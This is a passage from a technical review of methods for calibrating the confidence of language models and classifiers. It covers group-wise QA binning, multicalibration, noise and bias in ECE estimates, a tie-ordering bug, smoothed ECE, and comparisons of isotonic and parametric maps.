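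Van der Laan and Alaa replace squared error with other losses, including one that yields prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. On six data sets, their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. They also adapt the method to give guarantees across subgroups. In tests of that version, the set was wider when data were scarce. With outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its average width was 0.009 for 4,354 examples with 18 features each and 0.67 for 797 examples with 101 features.

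On the smaller data set, an ordinary single-valued correction roughly doubled the calibration error, from 0.010 to 0.021, so the wide set was a fair warning. But width isn't a fully reliable warning, because on another data set the correction raised the error from 0.007 to 0.010 even though the average width was only 0.010.

Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, extend Venn–Abers prediction to outcomes with no upper or lower limit. They report modest gains in accuracy, which disappear on smaller data sets.

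### Use on language models

Few studies have applied these methods to language models. Abbasli and colleagues describe BBQ in their 2025 review of language model uncertainty. Maddock and colleagues adapted it the same year to labels spread over many devices, but for classifiers rather than language models. A central server builds all the coarser binnings by merging narrow neighbouring bins in powers of two. Berta and colleagues leave language models for future work in their benchmark.

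Venn-Abers has come closer to practical use. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) was an early application. Giovannotti and Gammerman then applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024). They took 12,697 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and used the model's probability for "Yes" as the raw score. The label recorded whether the true answer was yes, not whether the model was right, so the confidence in a "no" answer is one minus the corrected value. They fitted the map on 2,541 questions and tested it on the other 10,156.

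Venn-Abers consistently had a lower ECE than temperature scaling. One version of the raw score, the probability of "Yes" among all possible tokens, was best calibrated at a temperature of about 1.8, and its calibration worsened quickly at higher or lower temperatures. Venn-Abers avoids this sensitivity when the score compares only "Yes" and "No", because changing the temperature then doesn't change how the scores rank the questions, and isotonic regression uses only that ranking.

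The comparison doesn't include plain isotonic regression or Platt scaling, so it can't show how much the second fit contributed. With 2,541 labels, $p_0$ and $p_1$ should be close for most questions, and a single isotonic fit with clipped ends would probably have had almost the same ECE. A stronger test would use a few hundred labelled answers, where the census results suggest that Venn-Abers helps more.

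## Fitting separate maps for different kinds of question

All the maps so far use only the raw score, so a geography answer and a medical answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 get the same corrected confidence. This is a mistake if the model is better at one subject than the other. Manggala and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that states a confidence of 0.8 on each of four equally common questions.

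| Group | Stated confidence | Chance that each answer is right | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Second | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.95 |

The average over all four questions is 0.8, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But someone who asks only questions from the first group gets right answers 65% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who asks only questions from the second.

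Manggala and colleagues therefore require calibration within each group $s$ of question-answer pairs:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\ \text{group}=s)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } s.$$

They call this *QA-calibration* and measure its error as the average gap within groups between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In the example, this error is 0.15, while the ordinary ECE is 0. With a single group, the two definitions are the same.

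Changing the confidences to 0.65 and 0.95 also lowers the expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225. This gain in resolution is possible because the map now has a second input, the group.

### Binning inside the cells of a tree

Free-form questions don't come with groups, so Manggala and colleagues create groups from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A small model, DistilBERT, turns each question-answer pair into 768 numbers. A *k-d tree*, which needs no labels, then splits the pairs at the median of one of these numbers, splits each half at the median of another, and so on. A tree with $d$ levels of splits has up to $2^d$ cells, which are the groups.

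In a seven-level tree for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one cell seemed to be about water and another about animals, while the questions in a third mostly shared their phrasing. A tree like this uses only seven of the 768 numbers, so it is not surprising that some cells have no clear subject.

*QA binning* fits a separate map in each cell:

1. Assign each calibration answer to its cell.
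2. In a cell with $n_s$ answers, fit histogram binning with $\lfloor n_s/b\rfloor$ equal-mass bins, where $b$ is the minimum number of answers per bin (50 by default).
3. Fit one more map to the whole calibration set, for questions that fall outside every cell.
4. For a new answer, find its cell and look up the raw score in that cell's map.

With 2,000 calibration answers spread evenly over eight cells, each cell has 250 answers, split into five bins of 50. The method then estimates 40 averages, each with a standard error of about 0.06 at an accuracy of 80%.

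Isotonic regression can replace binning inside each group. Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026) do this in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* for scores that estimate summary quality. They object that binning loses detail by averaging and requires choosing a bin size. Isotonic regression needs no bin size, but with right-or-wrong labels it still gives only a few flat blocks per group. Their labels are mostly grades between 0 and 1, which allow many more blocks.

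### Sharing information between cells

A finer tree gives more uniform cells but leaves fewer labels in each. Manggala and colleagues' second method, *scaling QA binning*, fits a curve across all the cells before binning. For an answer in cell $s$ with raw score $p$, the curve is

$$\sigma\big(\beta_0+u_s+(\beta_1+w_s)\,p\big).$$

All cells share $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, and the offsets $u_s$ and $w_s$ let each cell have its own level and slope. The model treats the offsets as draws from a common distribution centred on zero. This approach, which statisticians call *partial pooling*, pulls the offsets of a small cell strongly towards zero, so its curve stays close to the shared one, while the curve for a large cell can follow that cell's labels.

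A simplified version without the raw score shows the effect. Suppose the overall accuracy is 0.7 and the cells' true accuracies vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of a label is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the best weighted average for a cell is the m-estimation formula from the section on histogram binning, with $m = 0.21/0.1^2 = 21$. A cell with 4 right answers out of 10 gets (4 + 0.7 × 21)/(10 + 21) = 0.60, while a cell with 80 out of 200 gets 0.43. Partial pooling estimates how much the cells differ, and so in effect sets $m$ from the data.

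The method fits the curve on half of the calibration set, then uses the other half to bin and average the fitted values within each cell, as in ordinary scaling-binning.

### How the number of labels multiplies

The guarantee for equal-mass binning carries over to cells. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every confidence in every cell is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(2N/(b\alpha)\big)}{2(b-1)}}+\nu$$

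of the true share correct, where $N$ is the size of the calibration set. As in the bound for scaling-binning, $\nu$ is the fitted curve's largest error, so it is zero for QA binning. $N/b$ is the total number of bins in all the cells together, so extra cells barely change the number of answers needed per bin. They do multiply the number of bins to fill. For $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$ and cells of equal size, QA binning needs the following numbers of labels.

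| Levels in the tree | Cells | Answers per bin, with five bins per cell | Labels in total, five bins per cell | Labels in total, one bin per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 232 | 1,160 | 150 |
| 2 | 4 | 301 | 6,000 | 880 |
| 4 | 16 | 370 | 30,000 | 4,600 |
| 6 | 64 | 440 | 141,000 | 23,000 |

The default of 50 answers per bin falls far short of this, giving a tolerance of 0.25 with 1,000 labels. For a tolerance of 0.1 with the same number of labels, Manggala and colleagues suggest about 300 answers per bin, which leaves three bins in total.

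Rare kinds of question make this requirement harder to meet. If medical questions are 2% of the traffic, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 20 medical answers. But each cell has its own map, so a team can label extra medical answers, picked at random within that cell, without biasing the other maps.

Separate maps can lower the Brier score with fewer labels than the guarantee requires. Splitting one map with $B$ bins into $G$ maps adds about $(G-1)Bv/n$ of noise to the score, where $v$ is the average variance of a label and $n$ is the number of labels, but removes an error of $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the typical difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy at the same raw score. With 2,000 labels, eight groups, five bins and $v = 0.19$, splitting lowers the score if $\tau$ is above 0.06. With 1,000 labels and 16 groups, $\tau$ has to be above 0.12. The groups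 in the four-question example have a $\tau$ of 0.15, which is above both thresholds.

A parametric map for each group needs fewer labels than a nonparametric one. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) treats each language as a group. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. Temperature scaling with 500 labelled items per language lowered the average ECE within languages from 4.1% to 2.9%. In a separate test, the paper set a confidence threshold for each language, with a target of 95% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.7% with 50 labelled items and 94.7% with 200.

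### What the experiments found

Manggala and colleagues tested their methods on five question-answering benchmarks: MMLU, TriviaQA, SciQ, BigBench and OpenBookQA, with 4,835 to 20,320 questions each. Mistral and Gemma models answered the questions and gave their confidence either as a number or as a phrase from a list. Llama 3.1 judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer. For each benchmark, they used 20% of the data to build the tree, 60% to fit the maps, 10% to choose settings such as the tree's depth, and 10% to test the results.

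On MMLU, the errors within cells were as follows.

| Method | Mistral, phrase | Gemma, phrase | Mistral, number | Gemma, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.532 | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Histogram binning | 0.392 | 0.385 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Scaling-binning | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.362 | 0.361 |
| Platt scaling | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| QA binning | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
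| Scaling QA binning, one curve for all cells | 0.163 | 0.181 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Scaling QA binning, partial pooling | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.151 |

The paper's main reported gain of around 10% to 40% matches a comparison with Platt scaling, the best of the older methods here. The best group-wise method reduced error by 10% for Gemma with phrases and 42% for Mistral with numbers. The gains on SciQ and TriviaQA were between 15% and 35%. The grouping method had little effect on OpenBookQA with Mistral, where the best error stayed between 0.220 and 0.240 with a different embedding model or k-means clustering.

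Separate treatment of the groups probably did not cause most of this gain. The version with one curve for all cells barely distinguishes between the cells, because it averages the same curve in each of them. In the four-question example, it would return about 0.8 for both groups. Yet on MMLU it did almost as well as partial pooling, and its error was less than half that of scaling-binning, which averages the same kind of curve over bins that ignore the cells.

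Some of the errors are also suspiciously large. If a confidence is calibrated on average, its error within groups can't exceed 0.5, and it approaches that limit only if the answers in nearly every group are all correct or all wrong. Histogram binning had an error of 0.486 on SciQ with Gemma and phrases. Accuracy doesn't split that sharply between real subjects, so the measurement probably inflated the error, perhaps because some test groups contained too few answers.

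The other test was selective answering, where a system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Manggala and colleagues measured the accuracy of the system's answers at thresholds from 0 to 1 and took the area under the resulting curve. They report gains of up to 30%. On MMLU, with Gemma's confidence expressed in numbers, QA binning raised the area from 0.258 for the uncorrected confidences to 0.345. But with Mistral's confidence expressed in phrases, the best group-wise method only equalled the uncorrected 0.269. On SciQ, with Gemma and phrases, it was worse than the uncorrected confidences, at 0.366 against 0.403.

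High confidence also increases this area, even when it doesn't improve the ranking of answers. If thresholds that no answer reaches count as zero, a model with 40% accuracy scores 0.40 if it always states 100% confidence and 0.16 if it always states a calibrated 40%. This may be why histogram binning scored only 0.139 for Mistral with phrases on MMLU, about half the uncorrected figure. A larger area is therefore weak evidence of better ranking.

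### Patching one map for overlapping groups

Cells of a tree can't overlap, but a question can be both mathematical and hard. *Multicalibration*, a notion from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to language models. Their starting point is an algorithm that corrects a single shared map in small steps:

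1. Round the confidences to a grid.
2. For each group and each confidence value, compare the confidence with the share correct.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of all answers.
4. Shift the confidence of those answers to their share correct, round again, and repeat until all the weighted gaps are small.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on 400 answers, 100 of each kind below, and the groups are "maths" and "hard".

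| Kind of question | Share correct | Start | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and hard | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maths, not hard | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard, not maths | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Hard questions have the largest gap. The model answers 60% of them correctly, so the first patch sets their confidence to 0.6. That confidence is now too high for the maths questions at 0.6 and too low for the other hard questions, and two more patches correct these errors. Each patch lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by the weighted squared gap it removes, and the three patches together lower it by 0.025.

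Later patches may rest on very few answers, and the basic algorithm overfits. On MMLU, averaged over four models with up to 13 billion parameters, its Brier score on test data was 0.252, worse than the 0.230 of histogram binning without groups. Detommaso and colleagues changed the algorithm to patch all answers above or below some confidence, not just those at one value. They also fit a Platt curve to each patch instead of a constant shift, and they stop when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer falls or a patch covers too few answers. The larger patches helped most. The improved version scored 0.225 on MMLU, and across six benchmarks its Brier score ranged from 0.0003 worse to 0.005 better than that of histogram binning.

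They also checked calibration on MMLU's 16 subject areas, using groups that a language model had assigned. The improved version had a lower squared calibration error than Platt scaling without groups in all 16, though often only slightly. The error was 0.0064 against 0.0070 in medicine, and 0.0237 against 0.0377 in security. This is better evidence for using groups than the tree experiments, but it suggests the benefit is modest.

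A simpler method, logistic regression with one adjustment per group, did about as well on the Brier score, with 0.224 on MMLU. It makes the average confidence in each group match the group's accuracy but doesn't guarantee calibration at each confidence value. With about a thousand labels, it seems a better first step than binning each group separately, because with 16 groups it adds 16 numbers to estimate instead of 75.

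### Who chooses the groups

Manggala and colleagues say that a group should be one that a user might care about, but in their experiments they chose the depth of the tree by its performance in selective answering. A cell chosen this way may improve measured performance, but a user learns little from being told that 65% of answers in cell 37 are right. Detommaso and colleagues can also form groups by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question is about mathematics or is ambiguous. People can understand these groups, but each new question needs extra model calls. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) uses hand-defined features, including table size and query complexity.

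Grouping questions by subject may not separate the answers whose confidence is too high from those whose confidence is too low. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer-security answers with a confidence of 70% to 80% after multicalibration by topic. The average confidence, 76.1%, was close to the accuracy, 74.7%. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

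Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that matter in their own right, such as medicine, from groups that are useful because they reveal errors. They had a language model label properties of the reasoning, such as expressed uncertainty or a revised claim, and grouped answers by these labels as well as by topic. For Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, this lowered the Brier score on held-out answers by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. It seems sensible for whoever is responsible for the system to decide which groups must be calibrated, and to use validation data to choose which others to add.

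### Questions that belong to no group

In the maths example, the questions that were neither mathematical nor hard kept a confidence of 0.8, although 90% of their answers were right. The algorithm only patches groups on its list, as Fedorova and colleagues also show with a small example. Adding a group that contains every question fixes this, because the leftover answers then show up as a separate gap between confidence and accuracy.

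QA binning uses its extra map, fitted to the whole calibration set, for questions that fall outside every cell. A question counts as outside if one of the embedding numbers used for splitting lies beyond the range recorded when the tree was built. Scaling QA binning sets the offsets $u_s$ and $w_s$ to zero for these questions, so the shared curve applies to them. Very few test questions in the experiments fell outside.

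A new kind of question can easily fall into an existing cell. A seven-level tree checks only seven of the 768 numbers, and a question about a subject absent from the calibration set may have ordinary values for all seven. It then gets a precise-looking confidence based on unrelated questions. Detommaso and colleagues limit their guarantee to prompts distributed like the calibration set, and Manggala and colleagues list their fixed set of cells as a limitation because the range of questions may keep growing.

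When a new group has few labels, partial pooling can start with the shared curve and adjust it for the group as labels arrive. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* lists few-shot recalibration as a related method, which instead trains a model to predict a group's precision at each confidence threshold from a few examples. This prediction depends on the new group resembling the groups used for training, so a team would still need some labelled answers from the new group to check it.

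## Checking the corrected confidences

Testing a fitted map requires labelled answers that were not used to fit it or choose its settings. If the map has few distinct outputs, as with histogram binning or isotonic regression, the answers can be grouped by output, so the check needs no separate bins.

### Grouping by exact output

1. Apply the finished map to every test answer.
2. Group the answers that have exactly the same corrected confidence.
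3. Compare each group's share correct with its confidence.
4. Put an interval around each share correct, because small groups are noisy.

Suppose an isotonic map with five outputs gives these results on 500 new answers (the numbers are invented).

| Corrected confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 60 | 27 | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 90 | 50 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.68 |
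| 0.75 | 150 | 108 | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 140 | 121 | 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.93 |

These are Wilson intervals, which never go outside the range from 0 to 1. For a group of $m$ answers with share correct $\hat p$, the ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{m}},$$

with $z = 2.58$ for 99%. Using 99% for each of the five groups means that all five intervals contain the true accuracies about 95% of the time.

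Only the top output, 0.95, fails the check, because it lies above its interval. People are also most likely to act on this output without review. The output of 0.40 passes, but its interval is so wide that passing is weak evidence that 0.40 is accurate. A team can narrow an interval by labelling more randomly chosen answers from that group alone, since it can compute confidences and group the answers before labelling any. If the team changes the 0.95 after seeing this table, it needs new test answers to judge the changed map.

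### A perfect map still shows an error

The five-output map has an ECE of (3 + 4 + 4.5 + 2 + 6)/500 = 0.039, where each term in the sum is the gap between the expected and actual number of correct answers for one output. Most of this error could be noise.

To see how much error noise can produce, take a perfectly calibrated map with 10 outputs and 50 test answers at each, and suppose accuracy is near 0.7 throughout. The share correct in a group then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/50} = 0.065$. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which is 0.05 here. ECE averages absolute values, so a group that is too high can't cancel one that is too low, and the perfect map shows an ECE of about 0.05. With $B$ equal groups, $n$ test answers and a label variance of $v$, noise alone gives about

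$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{Bv}{n}}.$$

Getting this down to 0.01 with ten outputs would take about 13,000 test answers.

A simulation can estimate the ECE that a map would show by chance if its outputs were perfectly calibrated. It gives each test answer an artificial label that is 1 with probability equal to the corrected confidence, computes the ECE from these labels, and averages the result over a thousand repetitions. For the map in the table, the average would be about 0.031, so the measured 0.039 is weak evidence of miscalibration, even though the 0.95 output fails its individual check.

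Gupta and Ramdas argue that this noise is unlikely to help some methods and hurt others, so comparisons between methods remain reliable. That seems right for maps with similar numbers of outputs, but otherwise the noise favours the map that has merged more answers. With 500 test answers and an accuracy of 0.7, it gives a constant map an ECE of 0.016 and a ten-output map an ECE of 0.05.

### Bins hide errors in a continuous map

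After Platt or temperature scaling, nearly every answer has its own confidence, so the test has to group answers into bins. This causes the opposite problem, because errors within a bin can cancel out. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of answers at 0.72 and 0.78, and their true accuracies are 0.82 and 0.68. Every confidence is off by 0.10, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero.

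Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They tested this on ImageNet with a classifier that was right 64.3% of the time. They fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, set equal-mass bins on 5,000 and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. Measured with finer bins, it was at least twice that. Finer bins give noisier estimates, so such a test needs many labels.

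With a few hundred test answers, a binned ECE for a continuous map can be too high or too low, and the number alone doesn't show which. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) recommends adding the bin width to the result if bins are unavoidable. For 15 equal-width bins this adds about 0.07, which is often more than the error being measured. If the map is a step function, grouping answers by their exact output confidence prevents errors from canceling within a bin and leaves only the upward bias from noise.

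### Correcting the squared error

If the error is squared, one can subtract the noise. For each output $c$, let $n_c$ be the number of test answers and $\bar y_c$ their share correct. The *plug-in estimate* of the squared calibration error puts the observed shares straight into the definition:

$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,(c-\bar y_c)^2.$$

On average, each squared gap is too large by the variance of $\bar y_c$. That variance is $p(1-p)/n_c$ for a true accuracy of $p$, and $\bar y_c(1-\bar y_c)/(n_c-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of it. Subtracting it gives the *debiased estimate*:

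$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\left[(c-\bar y_c)^2-\frac{\bar y_c(1-\bar y_c)}{n_c-1}\right].$$

For the five-output map, the plug-in estimate is 0.0022 and the debiased estimate is 0.0003. Their square roots, which are on the same scale as a confidence, are 0.047 and 0.017. The debiased estimate is still noisy and can be negative. A negative value is no sign of miscalibration.

The formula comes from weather forecasting, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how many test answers it saves. Estimating a squared error of $\mathcal{E}^2$ to within half its value takes on the order of $B/\mathcal{E}^2$ answers with the plug-in estimate and $\sqrt{B}/\mathcal{E}^2$ with the debiased one, ignoring logarithms. The plug-in estimate requires more because the biases from all $B$ groups add up, while the random errors that remain after debiasing partly cancel. Ignoring constants, the debiased estimate requires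 about a third as many answers for 10 groups and a tenth as many for 100.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove in *V-ECE* that no estimate of ECE itself can be unbiased, even in a very simple case, and propose an estimate that tends to be too low. They fit a second recalibration map to part of the test set and use it on the rest only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. They then average (confidence − label) where the second map's value is below the confidence and (label − confidence) where it is above. If the second map gets the direction wrong, the estimate falls, so on average it can't exceed the true ECE.

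They tested this on 176 classifiers for tabular data, using artificial labels drawn from known probabilities so that the true error was known. Most estimates that used the same answers for fitting and measuring were too high on 69% to 98% of the draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the new type. For the squared error, their recommended version was also more accurate than the debiased estimate. But the older type was better at ranking a data set's eight models by ECE. The bias therefore matters most when someone reports the error as a number. For a step map, the plug-in ECE tends to be too high and the held-out estimate too low, so reporting both gives a rough range.

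### Tied outputs sorted by label

Many programs compute ECE with equal-mass bins regardless of the calibration map, and the result can be badly wrong when confidences are tied. Suppose ten test answers all have a confidence of 0.7, and the file lists the three wrong answers before the seven right ones. The confidence matches the share correct, so the ECE should be 0. But if a program sorts by confidence and keeps ties in file order, five bins of two have shares correct of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the ECE is (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.36.

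Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, traced an error in an earlier version of the same work to this fault. Isotonic regression had collapsed to a constant of 0.838 on images of which 83.0% were fake, so the true gap was 0.008. The program reported 0.268. If every bin holds only one kind of label, a constant equal to the overall share $p$ gets an ECE of

$$(1-p)\,p+p\,(1-p)=2p(1-p),$$

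because a share $1-p$ of the bins are off by $p$ and the rest are off by $1-p$.

The fault does the most harm when the raw score is weak, because isotonic regression then merges nearly all the scores. In Biswas's data, it falsely made weaker detectors seem impossible to calibrate. For one detector, the correlation between AUROC and ECE after recalibration was −0.86 with the faulty code and +0.01 with the corrected code. The corrected code also eliminated apparent differences in calibration between demographic groups. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, had already warned that ties make binned statistics depend on the order of the data, but the effect was random in that work, which concerned numerical predictions.

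Biswas corrects the fault by breaking ties at random, and confirms that the result agrees with grouping by exact value. Grouping works better for small test sets, because random tie-breaking still splits answers with the same confidence into many bins, each with its own noise. For example, if a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.83 and its true accuracy was also 0.83, then with 500 test answers and 15 bins the ECE would average about 0.05 after random tie-breaking and 0.013 after grouping.

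You can test any ECE program for the fault by sorting a file of answers by label, giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence, and checking that the ECE is close to zero.

### Validity plots

An ECE of 0.039 could mean that every confidence is off by about 0.04 or that a few are off by much more. Gupta and Ramdas introduced the *validity plot* to distinguish these cases. For each tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the horizontal axis, it shows the share of test answers whose confidence is within $\varepsilon$ of their group's accuracy.

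For the five-output map, the curve rises in five steps.

| Tolerance | Output that comes within it | Share of answers within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.85 | 28% |
| 0.030 | 0.75 | 58% |
| 0.044 | 0.60 | 76% |
| 0.050 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 0.100 | 0.95 | 100% |

The plot supports statements such as "88% of answers have a confidence within 0.05 of the share correct". The area above the curve is the ECE, so a curve that rises sooner means a smaller average error. Noise in the test labels lowers the curve for the same reason that it raises ECE. The plot doesn't show which outputs are wrong or in which direction, so it belongs beside the table of groups.

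Conditional calibration requires every output to be accurate at once, so Gupta and Ramdas plot how often the *largest* gap is within $\varepsilon$. A single test set gives only a yes or no, so they repeat the experiment with many calibration and test sets and average the results. This requires a large pool of labelled answers, which few teams will have.

### Comparing with a constant

Any corrected confidence should be compared with a baseline that gives every answer the average accuracy of the calibration set. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this baseline on an ImageNet classifier, with 10,000 images for calibration and 40,000 for testing.

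| Confidence | ECE | Brier score over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Constant | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant's ECE is less than a tenth of temperature scaling's. Accuracy can't reveal the problem, because replacing the confidence doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers reported only accuracy and ECE or its variants. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of language model confidence, gives the same warning and reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE.

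On the 500 invented answers, assume the calibration accuracy was 0.70.

| Map | ECE | Brier score | Resolution | AUROC | Distinct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic, five outputs | 0.039 | 0.185 | 0.021 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Constant 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The isotonic map lowers the Brier score by 0.019. To check whether this could be chance, we can take the difference between the two squared errors for each answer and compute the standard error of the average difference. Here it is 0.006, so the gain is about three standard errors. A correction must also improve on the raw score, which the same paired comparison can test.

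Confidences with similar ECEs can differ greatly in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of language model confidence with ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, a spread well within the margin of error. Yet the consensus-based confidence had more than twice the resolution of the stated one. The three were measured on different sets of questions, which may explain part of that gap. Biswas found a similar pattern in 61 combinations of detector and image generator. After recalibration with labels, all had an ECE of at most 0.06, while resolution was strongly correlated with AUROC (0.87).

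Noise also inflates resolution, by about $(B-1)v/n$, or 0.0015 for the isotonic map in the table. The Brier score needs no such correction because the extra calibration error and the extra resolution cancel.

An evaluation should report AUROC for both the raw score and the corrected confidence, to show how much the ties have lowered it. It should also report the number of distinct outputs and the size of the largest group of tied answers, since a map with ten outputs can still give most answers the same confidence.

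### Smoothed calibration error

ECE is measured differently for step maps and continuous maps. Grouping answers by exact confidence shows all of a step map's errors, while binning hides some of a continuous map's. ECE can also jump when confidences barely change. Suppose half of all answers are right and every answer has a confidence of 0.5, so the ECE is 0. Moving the right answers to 0.499 and the wrong ones to 0.501 raises the true ECE to 0.501. Replacing flat isotonic blocks with slightly sloping lines can cause the same kind of jump.

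Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with weighted averages. At each point $t$ between 0 and 1, they average the differences between label $y_i$ and confidence $c_i$, giving most weight to answers with a confidence near $t$. The *smoothed calibration error* adds up the absolute values of these averages:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left\lvert\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right\rvert dt.$$

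$K_\sigma$ is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, folded back at 0 and 1 so no weight falls outside that range. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, a width of 0.05 gives a smoothed error of about 0.008.

More smoothing never raises the smoothed error. Błasiok and Nakkiran use this to set the width automatically, by finding the one $\sigma$ at which the smoothed error equals $\sigma$. They prove that the smoothed error at this width is at least half the *distance to calibration* and at most twice the square root of that distance. The distance to calibration is roughly the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated.

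*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses this measure for language models because the settings of ordinary ECE make methods hard to compare. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the smoothing width at 0.05, so that the result resembles an ECE with bins of that width. A fixed width seems preferable for comparing a step map with a continuous one because both get the same amount of smoothing, although the theoretical guarantee is slightly weaker.

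Smoothing can hide errors too. Suppose a step map returns 0.80 for half the answers and 0.84 for the rest, but the first half are correct 84% of the time and the rest 80%. The ECE is 0.04, but the smoothed error at a width of 0.05 is about 0.012, because the two errors lie close together and mostly cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran advise using each value as its own bin when a forecaster states only a few probabilities, such as multiples of 10%. The table of exact outputs therefore remains the main check for a step map, and the smoothed error is useful when the comparison includes a continuous map.

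## Choosing between non-parametric and parametric maps for a language model

In theory, a parametric map suits a small calibration set, and a non-parametric map suits a large one or an error with an unusual shape. Experiments from 2026 on language models partly support this, but many of them compare maps by ECE alone, and a constant confidence would have achieved much of the improvement they report.

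### One parameter or two

Ma and colleagues compared isotonic regression with parametric maps on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of maths questions. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 97%. They fitted the maps on 7,473 answers and tested them on 1,319 for GSM8K, with 919 and 400 for GSMHard, and 700 and 300 for SVAMP.

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the mean answer-token probability had an ECE of 0.622. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.064 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.110), and the parametric map lowered it to 0.091 (0.062 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, but isotonic regression also had the lower ECE in the other 14 combinations of model and dataset.

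That parametric map was temperature scaling, which has only one parameter. For the probability of "True", Ma and colleagues used Platt scaling, which has two, and isotonic regression no longer had an advantage.

| Raw score | Parametric map | Average ECE before | After isotonic regression | After parametric map | Isotonic regression lower in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | temperature | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 15 of 15 |
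| Answer tokens, geometric mean | temperature | 0.261 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 14 of 15 |
| Probability of "True" | Platt | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 6 of 15, with 1 tie |

The raw scores differ as well as the maps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second parameter. Still, the second parameter is the most likely explanation, because it lets Platt scaling shift all the confidences as well as stretch them. A comparison of isotonic regression with temperature scaling is therefore weak evidence about parametric maps in general.

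Isotonic regression has no clear advantage in Brier score, even over temperature scaling. The last column below gives the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, of a constant confidence equal to the test accuracy $a$.

| Model and dataset | ECE, isotonic | ECE, temperature | Brier, isotonic | Brier, temperature | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.080 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
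| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
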